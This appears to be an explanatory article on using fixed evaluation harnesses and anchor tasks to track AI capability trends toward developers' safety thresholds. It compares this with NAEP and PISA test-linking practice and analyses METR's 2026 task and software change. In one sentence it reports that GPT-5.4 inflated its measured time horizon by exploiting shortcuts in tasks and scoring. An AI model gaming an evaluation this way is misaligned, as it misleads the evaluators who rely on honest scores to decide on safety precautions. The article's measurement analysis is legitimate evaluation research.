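# Fixed harnesses and anchor tasks as early warning that AI systems are nearing capability thresholds

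## What is held fixed, and what the warning is for

Fixed harnesses and anchor tasks help evaluators compare AI systems that appear months or years apart. A harness, often called a "scaffold", is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and lets it act in a loop. An anchor task is one that evaluators give in the same form to successive models. If the harness and a core set of tasks stay the same, a change in score should reflect a change in the model, and evaluators can project the trend in scores forward. Long-running school assessments similarly repeat some questions from year to year so that statisticians can place the results on one scale, a process testing specialists call linking.

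The trend matters because several AI developers have published safety policies that call for stronger precautions once a model reaches a given level of ability. These take time to build, so a developer needs warning before a model reaches that level to have the precautions ready in time.

### What a test of "a model" tests

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so anyone who wants to know whether it can fix a bug must first connect it to a computer. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do on their own, used a basic harness for most of the models in the study that began its best-known series of measurements, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The harness let the model issue commands in Python, a programming language, and Bash, a language for operating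 a computer by typed commands. It also kept the record of the work short enough for the model to read. A run in a harness of this kind goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task's instructions and a description of the tools.
2. The model replies with a command, for example to list the files in a folder.
3. The harness runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the output to the record of the run.
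4. The harness sends the longer record back to the model, which chooses its next command. If the record has outgrown what the model can read at once, the harness first cuts the older parts.
5. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or exhausts its token budget, the maximum amount of text it may read and write on one task.
6. A scoring program checks the result and records a success or a failure.

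Every step involves choices that affect scores. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a harness that retries failed actions and preserves the state of the work may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, quantified the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from public code repositories. Changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

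Less visible parts of the set-up can matter as much. The developer Minimax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test in which a second language model plays the user, differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one. By contrast, when Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting on a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, average scores ranged only from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for a test that short. A task with fifty steps depends far more on the harness than a multiple-choice question does, and most of the tasks that bear on safety thresholds are long.

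The set of tasks can also change while the benchmark keeps its name. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the computing environment. A score therefore depends on both the model and the protocol, which is everything else in the evaluation: harness, token budget, number of attempts, task version, scoring and analysis.

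### Thresholds, and why a developer needs notice

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a safety policy calls for stronger precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, "High" and "Critical". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as ability that could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

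Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in December. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain.

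The acceleration route depends on a trend, which nobody can check without scores for several model generations on a common scale. Comparable measurement is therefore part of how this policy defines the threshold, as well as a way to see it approaching.

Short notice of a capability threshold disrupted OpenAI's work in the second half of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. The evaluations were a few days old, and OpenAI had reached the conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that lacked newly strengthened security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week halt in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on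 the company's latest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting for safer environments. Some of that delay followed from a separate security incident involving the company Hugging Face, so late notice does not account for all of it. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, less than four weeks after first raising the possibility publicly.

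Anthropic's case was slower and less clear. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to be released under existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which requires some way to measure the distance. In November 2026, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to a stock-market filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In an assessment dated one day earlier, the company had concluded that its newest released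 model did not meet the threshold. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

### How much better, and how good at most

An evaluator can ask how much better a new model is than the last one under the same conditions, or what the most it can do is. OpenAI treats these as different claims that need different harnesses. For a controlled comparison, the evaluator keeps tasks, scoring and budget fixed and runs the systems in a shared harness, or a small set of harnesses, chosen in advance. For a claim about capability, the evaluator uses the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably build. Epoch AI makes the same distinction in practice. It compares models in a standardised harness and assesses the frontier with leading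 commercial products such as Claude Code. It adds that tailoring the harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test.

A fixed protocol makes scores easier to compare because it rules out a change in the test setup as the reason they differ. Threshold decisions, however, depend on a model's maximum capability. The policies define thresholds by what a model can do, or would be able to do, and an attacker who wants to break into a power company will not use only the evaluator's harness.

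One example of the conflict is compaction, a small technical feature that condenses the record of a long run so that the model keeps the parts that matter. GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's simulated computer networks when the harness includes it. An evaluator whose fixed harness lacks compaction can compare GPT-5.5's score with those of earlier models, but the score underestimates what GPT-5.5 can do. Adding compaction gives a better estimate, but the evaluator then loses the comparison unless they retest the earlier models with it.

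The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scored in a test and what it could do with better tools, prompts, budget or training. It can be large. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation, according to results cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on a test for general-purpose assistants. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, METR has found that performance on some tasks differs more between elicitation methods than between model versions. If that holds widely, readers can learn little from a capability score reported without its protocol.

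Any gap that evaluators measure is also a minimum, because they can show that a better set-up raises the score but not that no better set-up exists. OpenAI recommends calling a result a lower bound if performance still rises as the budget grows. Kwa and colleagues treat their own figures as lower bounds, as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* notes, even though they spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the harness for two of their models.

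### Ability, difficulty and the time horizon

To turn successes and failures into a trend, evaluators need a scale. School testing supplies one in the item response model, a statistical model in which the chance of solving a task depends on the solver's ability and the task's difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the solver's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. With a = 1, a solver succeeds 73% of the time when its ability exceeds the task's difficulty by one unit, and 88% of the time when it exceeds it by two.

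The formula depends on ability θ and difficulty b only through their difference, θ − b, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. If this year's model takes this year's tasks and last year's model took last year's, a higher pass rate may mean that the model is more capable or that the tasks are easier, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Anchor tasks, which both models take, make it possible to tell, provided their difficulty hasn't changed. If a model solves an anchor task half the time and its successor solves it 73% of the time, then with a = 1 the successor's ability is one unit higher, even if other tasks have been added or removed.

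METR's measure is the same curve with a different source for b. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on most of their tasks, took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length t, and fitted

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where h is the model's time horizon. Put θ = log h, b = log t and a = β, and this is the item response formula. An ordinary item response analysis estimates difficulty from the answers of the test-takers, whereas METR reads it off the clock. The scale thereby gains a unit that a layman can grasp, at the price of an assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for models in a regular way.

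For example, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, would succeed half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so β(log h − log t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. In base 2, where one unit is one doubling of task length, the distance from 15 to 59 minutes is 1.98, so β is about 0.70. A four-hour task is 2.02 doublings above the 59-minute horizon, which gives a predicted success rate of 1/(1 + exp(0.70 × 2.02)), or about 19%. A successor with twice the horizon and the same β would succeed on the four-hour task about 33% of the time.

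The example gives both models the same β. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that simplification on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and a shared value predicted held-out results better than separate values on 11 of 12 measures. They also found a weakness in using human completion time to measure difficulty, because tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Increasing a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

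A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster, so it does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and varies from run to run on the rest.

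The estimate also depends on the rest of the protocol. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a horizon of roughly 13 hours, but the figure fell to about 6 hours after METR's reviewers excluded successes that the model had gained by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. METR's most recent capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that such capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

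### The constant-gap condition

A fixed harness yields one ability estimate per generation, and each estimate falls short of what the model could do by some elicitation gap. Write M for measured ability, G for the gap and M + G for attainable ability. From generation 1 to generation 2, attainable ability grows by

(M₂ − M₁) + (G₂ − G₁)

The evaluator observes the first bracket. The fixed harness gives the true trend only if the second bracket is close to zero, that is, if the gap, whatever its size, stays about the same from one generation to the next.

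On the time-horizon scale abilities are logarithms, so a constant gap is a constant ratio. Suppose the measured horizon doubles from one hour to two, and the first model could have reached two hours with a better set-up. The trend then depends on the second model's gap:

| Second model's attainable horizon | Gap, first and second model | True growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2×, then 2× | 4 ÷ 2 = 2× | 2× |
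| 8 hours | 2×, then 4× | 8 ÷ 2 = 4× | 2× |
| 2 hours | 2×, then none | none | 2× |

Even a constant gap between measured and attainable horizons delays the warning. If attainable horizons are k times the measured ones and both double every D days, models reach any given level D × log₂ k days before the chart shows it. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days for the models of 2019 to 2025. At that pace, a twofold gap makes the warning seven months late. An evaluator who knows k can correct for this by dividing the threshold by k, but cannot do so if the gap changes in an unknown way.

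There is good evidence that errors shared by all models, such as those in the tasks or human timings, have little effect on the trend. Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the slope of their trend than in any single model's horizon, because a batch of unusually easy or hard tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The elicitation gap, however, is specific to each model and harness, so there is no general reason for it to cancel.

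The gap between a model's score in a fixed harness and its score in a better one could narrow or widen over time. Epoch AI finds that the harness matters most for weaker models, which suggests that the gap narrows as models improve, making the measured trend too steep. GPT-5.5's gain from compaction suggests that the gap could instead widen, because newer models can use features that an old harness lacks.

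Using identical software also doesn't guarantee an identical gap. Kwa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 a slightly different harness because both seemed to struggle with tools in the usual one. This probably kept the gap steadier than strict consistency would have. METR now routinely tries each new model on a small development set of tasks, picks a suitable harness and fixes spurious failures before running the main test. This procedure keeps the effort METR puts into elicitation roughly constant, and the trend is sound to the extent that equal effort leaves equal gaps.

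## The 1986 reading anomaly in US school tests

Changes in test protocol were a problem in school testing decades before they were in AI evaluation. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey required by the US Congress, has tested samples of American pupils since 1969 to track changes in what they know. Between 1984 and 1986, its reading scores fell steeply among 17-year-olds, fell less among 9-year-olds and rose slightly among 13-year-olds. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, describes the fall among 17-year-olds as too drastic to be credible. NAEP had changed its booklets, its timetable and the order of its questions between the two tests.

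### Why officials doubted the fall

NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, argued that if reading had really declined so much in two years, everyone would have noticed. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that the 13-year-olds' reading scores and the results in other subjects looked normal. Test publishers and state officials told NAEP that their tests had shown no similar drop. NAEP held back its report on reading trends and looked for a cause.

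Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left the changes to the test itself, whose effect they could not estimate from the data they had. There were several:

- NAEP had changed how it defined the age groups and moved all three to a single testing period in spring, according to Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*. It had previously tested at three points in the school year.
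- The 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 test and asked pupils more questions about their background.
- The assessment now covered four subjects, and some booklets combined questions from more than one of them.
- Reading questions appeared at different places in the booklets, next to different questions.

The last change matters because the item response model gives each question one difficulty, wherever it appears. Pupils may be tired or short of time when they reach a question near the end of a booklet. If a question's new position makes it 0.2 units harder and a = 1, a pupil who used to have an even chance of answering it correctly now does so 45% of the time. An analyst who assumes the difficulty has stayed the same will conclude that the pupil's ability has fallen by 0.2.

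The US Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Haertel. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that most of them blamed the changes in design and administration. They noted that the gap between strong and weak readers was much wider in 1986 than in 1984, and suggested that the earlier date and the extra questions had hurt weaker pupils most. They also suspected the 1984 baseline, because stricter graduation rules may have temporarily pushed more weak students out of school, raising the average of the 17-year-olds who remained.

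Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, dissented, arguing that the declines were real and reflected changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics in the early grades. Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain such a fall. The move away from phonics also fits the results for 9-year-olds better than those for 17-year-olds, whose scores had fallen furthest. But the panel could not refute Chall with the 1984 and 1986 scores alone, since both the pupils and the test had changed.

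### Old and new versions in the same year

NAEP separated the two explanations by collecting new data. In 1988 it gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to samples of pupils in the same year, a design that testing specialists call a bridge study. If chance decides which pupils get which version, the two groups should have about the same average ability, so any difference in their scores beyond sampling noise comes from the version:

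version effect = score on the 1986 version − score on the 1984 version, both taken in 1988

true change from 1984 to 1986 = observed change − version effect

Suppose the observed change was −11 points and pupils in 1988 scored 8 points lower on the 1986 version than on the 1984 version. The true change would then be −3 points. This assumes that changing the version had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988.

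*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) presented the results. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the report concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. It attributed the large falls mainly to the different context in which pupils had met the 1984 questions. A small real decline remained possible, so Chall may have been partly right. The report described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP again declined to publish the 1986 scores.

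The report's best-known sentence is "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP include a new question in two consecutive assessments before using it for long-range trends, so that analysts would know how the question performed before relying on it. NAEP's new contract required extensive field tests of any change in design, and Lapointe accepted that this would slow change. *Rethinking “Standardization” in Testing* (2025) describes NAEP as still keeping its conditions standardised to follow the rule against changing the measure.

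But Beaton wrote in his next sentence that nobody could follow the rule exactly in practice. NAEP came close during the 1990s by running a long-term trend assessment with the same booklets and procedures in each round, alongside a main assessment that changed with the curriculum. Haertel finds that keeping the booklets and procedures fixed made the trend test increasingly obsolete and may have impaired its ability to measure change. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, gives the example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP asked in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had become better at science.

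The anomaly came to light because scores fell unexpectedly. If the new booklets had raised scores by a few points, officials might have credited recent school reforms. AI evaluators expect scores to rise, so they are unlikely to investigate when a new harness raises a model's score by a plausible amount.

### Linking two tests through shared questions

A bridge study compares two versions by giving them to equivalent groups. The other standard method uses questions that appear in both. Neither is as exact as a conversion between temperature scales, where 35 degrees Celsius is always 95 degrees Fahrenheit, as the National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) points out. Anchor-item linking estimates the conversion from data, as follows:

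1. The test designers repeat some questions, the anchors, from the old test in the new one. They keep each anchor's wording, position and neighbours the same where they can.
2. Analysts calibrate each test separately, which means that they fit an item response model to each year's answers. The model has no natural zero, so they usually set it at the average ability of that year's test-takers.
3. For each anchor, they subtract the new difficulty from the old one. If the new group is more able, an anchor looks easier relative to that group's average, and the difference is positive.
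4. They look for drift, that is, for anchors whose difference is far from the rest, and decide whether to keep them.
5. They average the remaining differences. This is the shift between the scales, and adding it to every ability and difficulty in the new calibration puts the new results on the old scale.
6. They estimate the linking error, which is the uncertainty that comes from having used these anchors rather than others. In the simplest version, it is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of anchors.

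Here the two calibrations differ only in their zero point. If their units also differ in size, the analysts must multiply one scale by a constant as well as shift it. The constant is typically the ratio of the standard deviations of the anchors' difficulties.

Take five anchors with these invented difficulties:

| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −1.10 | 0.30 |
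| 2 | −0.20 | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

With all five anchors, the mean shift is 2.28 ÷ 5 = 0.456 and the standard deviation is 0.362, so the linking error is 0.362 ÷ √5, or about 0.16. Without the fifth anchor, the mean shift is 1.18 ÷ 4 = 0.295, the standard deviation is 0.042 and the linking error is 0.042 ÷ √4, or about 0.02. Each calibration sets its own group's average ability to zero, so the mean shift is also the new group's gain in average ability. If an average member of the old group had a 50% chance of solving a question, an average member of the new group would have a 61% chance using all five anchors, or 57% without the fifth.

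Dropping the fifth anchor makes the result look eight times more precise and cuts the estimated gain by about a third. But the smaller linking error does not include the risk that dropping the anchor was a mistake. The estimates with and without it differ by 0.161, nearly eight times that smaller error. Taking the median of all five shifts (0.30) keeps every anchor but gives the outlier almost as little influence as dropping it would.

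Statistics can show that the fifth anchor is unusual, but not why. Its answer may have become public, in which case keeping it would exaggerate the gain. Or the new group may have improved greatly at a skill that only this anchor tests. If the five anchors were software tasks and only the fifth required hours of work, the outlier could be the earliest sign that models were approaching a threshold, and a routine drift check would delete that task.

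Evaluators can find out by writing several new tasks that need the same skill and giving them to both groups. If the new group gains about 1.1 on these too, the improvement is real, although it may be confined to that skill. If it gains about 0.3, the problem is with the original anchor. Evaluators can also set the rule for dropping anchors before they see the results, and publish the trend with and without the dropped anchors. NAEP's analysts rarely dropped anchors. In 1994, they treated three of 195 long-term trend reading questions as new because these no longer seemed to work as before.

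Using more anchors reduces the linking error because each one has less influence. NAEP linked its reading results for 17-year-olds through 71 questions in 1980, 53 in 1984 and 87 in 1988. With the same standard deviation of 0.362, 53 anchors would give a linking error of 0.05, compared with 0.16 for five. But that calculation treats the anchors as independent. Mazzeo and von Davier, in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, warn that questions about the same reading passage may be statistically dependent. Software tasks from the same code repository could be too. If the shifts of n anchors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the linking error grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For five anchors with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √3, or about 1.7.

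The linking error also does not reflect changes that affect all anchors equally. If a new booklet makes every anchor 0.2 units harder, the estimated gain falls by 0.2, but the linking error stays the same because the anchors still agree with one another. A drift check does not detect the change either. Shared questions alone therefore could not resolve the 1986 anomaly, and a change of harness calls for a bridge study even when every task is an anchor.

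### How PISA handles linking error and changes of format

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in many countries on reading, mathematics and science. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs it, set each scale when the subject was first the main focus: reading in 2000, mathematics in 2003 and science in 2006. On each scale, 500 points was the average across OECD countries and 100 points was the standard deviation. Analysts link later rounds back to these scales, and the uncertainty they report for a trend includes both sampling error and linking error, as Robitzsch and Lüdtke, in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, explain. The two combine as

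standard error of the change = √(S₁² + S₂² + L²)

where S₁ and S₂ are the sampling errors of the two rounds and L is the linking error. Suppose each sampling error is 2.5 points and the linking error is 4 points. The standard error is then 5.3 points, and a country's average must change by about 10.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If analysts ignored the linking error, a change of 7 points would be enough. Testing more pupils reduces S₁ and S₂ but leaves L as it was.

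Mazzeo and von Davier drew directly on NAEP's experience when they reviewed PISA's design in 2008. They found consistent evidence that a question's position and surroundings affected PISA results, including on the anchor questions. They advised PISA to use more anchors, repeat whole clusters of questions in the same position and with the same timing, and run a bridge study if it changed the design. PISA has since tried to spread position effects evenly. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), each question in the 2022 mathematics test appeared equally often at every stage. This balancing stops a question's difficulty from depending on one position, but position can still affect an individual pupil's results.

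PISA's closest counterpart to a change of harness came in 2015, when most countries moved from paper to computer. In a field trial before the switch, the organisers randomly assigned pupils to one format or the other. They used the questions that were equally difficult in both formats to link the 2015 test to earlier rounds, and gave the other questions a separate difficulty for each format. This served as both a bridge study and a drift check. Its weakness is that it corrects only for the average effect across countries, and Mazzeo and von Davier had cautioned that context effects may differ between countries.

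Changes in test procedure can affect some pupils' scores more than others. In 2004 NAEP revised its long-term trend assessment, dropping the tape recordings that had paced pupils through the questions and giving extra help to pupils with disabilities. It tested some pupils under the old procedures and some under the new. The average reading score of 9-year-olds was 219 under the old procedures and 216 under the new. The difference was 1 point at the 90th percentile and 7 points at the 10th. Haertel traces much of this pattern to the extra help, which brought more pupils with disabilities into the sample. NAEP could not correct the trend by adding 3 points to every score, so it started a new trend line and published both results for 2004. For its move from paper to tablets in 2017, it again planned to test smaller samples on paper at the same time.

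Haertel notes that the random errors of successive links accumulate, even when procedures stay the same. If each link has an independent error of 0.02, a chain of nine has an error of 0.02 × √9, or 0.06. A programme that releases results often can limit this accumulation by linking each new test directly to the original anchors, provided those anchors have not drifted.

The latest PISA results, published in September 2026, raise similar questions. *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (Sawchuk, 2026) reported that pupils in most industrialised countries read less well in 2025 than three years earlier. A fall in many countries at once is weaker evidence of a real decline than it seems, because all the countries' scores depend on the same link to the earlier scale. Results from other tests are a better check, and NAEP's officials sought them in 1987.

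A second finding, that pupils from advantaged families had declined most, may have come from a change outside the reading test. *One of the most striking conclusions from PISA 2025 may be wrong!* (Pedro, 2026) describes a working paper by Marc Colomer and colleagues on PISA's index of family background. The index measured home possessions quite differently in 2025 than in 2022, so "advantaged" may not have meant the same kind of pupil in both years. METR's time horizon has a similar risk, because new estimates of how long tasks take people would change the trend even if every model's successes and failures stayed the same.

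### What carries over to AI models

By 1988 the 17-year-olds of 1984 had left school, so NAEP could only compare different pupils, but an AI evaluator who still has access to an old model can run it again in a new harness. The model does not tire or remember the first test, and repeated runs average out the randomness in its answers. Linking two versions of a test by giving both to the same test-takers is called common-person linking. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to align groups of benchmark questions that the same models have answered.

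Running an old model and its successor in both harnesses gives four results. With invented abilities, they might look like this:

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Successor | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Growth between models | 0.5 | 0.7 | |

An evaluator who compared the old model in the old harness with its successor in the new one would report growth of 1.1, at least 0.4 of which comes from the harness. The right-hand column also tests the constant-gap condition. The new harness helps the successor more than it helps the old model, so the old harness understated growth by 0.2 relative to the new one.

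An evaluator with several models can treat each model's gain from the new harness like an anchor's shift, and use the spread of the gains to estimate a linking error. But NAEP tested about 100,000 pupils, whereas an evaluator may have five or ten models, several of them from the same developer and trained on similar data. Their gains are likely to be correlated, so the simple formula would understate the linking error. The models are also not a random sample of future models. If the next model can use a feature of the new harness that none of the old ones could, the old models' average gain is a poor guide to the new model's gain.

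Developers withdraw old models from service, and an evaluator who changes the harness after that cannot test those models on the new harness. It is therefore safest to run a bridge study while the old and new models are both available, even if nobody has yet decided to retire the old harness.

Anchors are also harder to keep secret in AI testing than in school testing. NAEP published roughly half of its 1970–71 reading questions, never reused those, and kept the rest for later tests. A pupil who saw a secret question could pass it on to a few friends, but if a model is trained on a published task and its solution, every copy of the model may retain them. Withholding the tasks from the public does not fully solve this, because an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the anchors there each time.

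## METR's change of tasks and software in January 2026

In January 2026, METR changed the tasks and the software behind its time-horizon series. Either change could have shifted a model's measured horizon, much as the new booklets or the new timetable could have shifted pupils' scores in 1986. METR reran some of the same models under the new conditions and published enough results for others to analyse the change as a linking study, although it had not planned it as one.

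### The old and new versions

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the first version had 170 tasks. METR removed 15, altered 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. Of the altered tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new estimate of how long they take people, and 13 both. The new tasks all came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. They had passed METR's quality checks only after the original study. METR altered or removed tasks mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily gain credit without doing the work.

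The new version also has more long tasks, which METR needed to measure the strongest models. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old version, and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt.

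METR switched its software from Vivaria, a platform it built in 2023, to Inspect, a widely used open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute. These platforms start the isolated computers, run the harness and record the results. The harness and its prompts also differed somewhat between the two platforms.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured with the first version. Developers had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to how the harness calls tools, and some models were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

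### Separating the software from the tasks

METR ran five models on the old tasks under both platforms, and ran three of the five on the new tasks under both as well. These are the estimated 50% time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
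| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | | |

On the old tasks, moving to Inspect lowered the horizons of three models and raised those of two. The average change was a fall of about 6%. If the five changes are a random sample of the switch's effects, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from a fall of a third to a rise of about 30%. Five models are therefore too few to show that the average effect is small.

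METR also ran a more sensitive test, comparing each model's scores on the same task under the two platforms so that differences in difficulty between tasks could not obscure the result. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, for reasons METR could not identify. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, a proportionally larger change than o3's fall, but the rise was not statistically significant. A strong model's horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks, so a few extra successes can raise it a lot while hardly changing the average score. In a task-by-task comparison, Vivaria gave the higher score on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three.

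On the new tasks, the three models had almost the same horizons under both platforms. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates. The table supports this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for o3 the software's share depends on which change is counted first. o3's horizon rose by 27% overall, from 94 minutes to 119. If the software change is counted first, the software seems to have lowered the horizon by 17% and the tasks to have raised it by 53%. If the task change is counted first, the tasks seem to have raised it by 23% and the software by 3%. o3 may have done worse under Inspect on the flawed tasks that METR repaired or removed, or the difference may be noise. Running o3 repeatedly on those tasks alone could show which explanation is right.

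A small average effect can also hide a change in the trend if the effect differs between models. On the old tasks, the horizon grew 31-fold from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 under Vivaria and 45-fold under Inspect, a difference of about half a doubling. Most of that difference comes from GPT-4o's lower score under Inspect.

### A steeper trend from the same models

METR's published table has estimates from both versions for seven models. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 differ slightly from those in the platform comparison.

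| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

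METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid, but 20% is roughly the reduction in the estimated doubling time, from 165 days to 131. Growth is about a quarter faster, because the number of doublings in a given period rises by a factor of 165 ÷ 131 = 1.26. Over a year, horizons grow 4.6-fold under the old estimate and 6.9-fold under the new one.

The seven models' horizons fell by 4% on average, but those of the two GPT-4 models fell by nearly half, while the other five rose by an average of 23%. Converting old results to the new version would therefore require stretching the log scale as well as shifting it by a constant factor. For these seven models, the stretch estimated from the standard deviations of the log horizons is 1.27, almost exactly the factor by which the growth rate increased. The same models were measured in both versions, so the stretch comes from the new measurement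 conditions rather than any change in the models.

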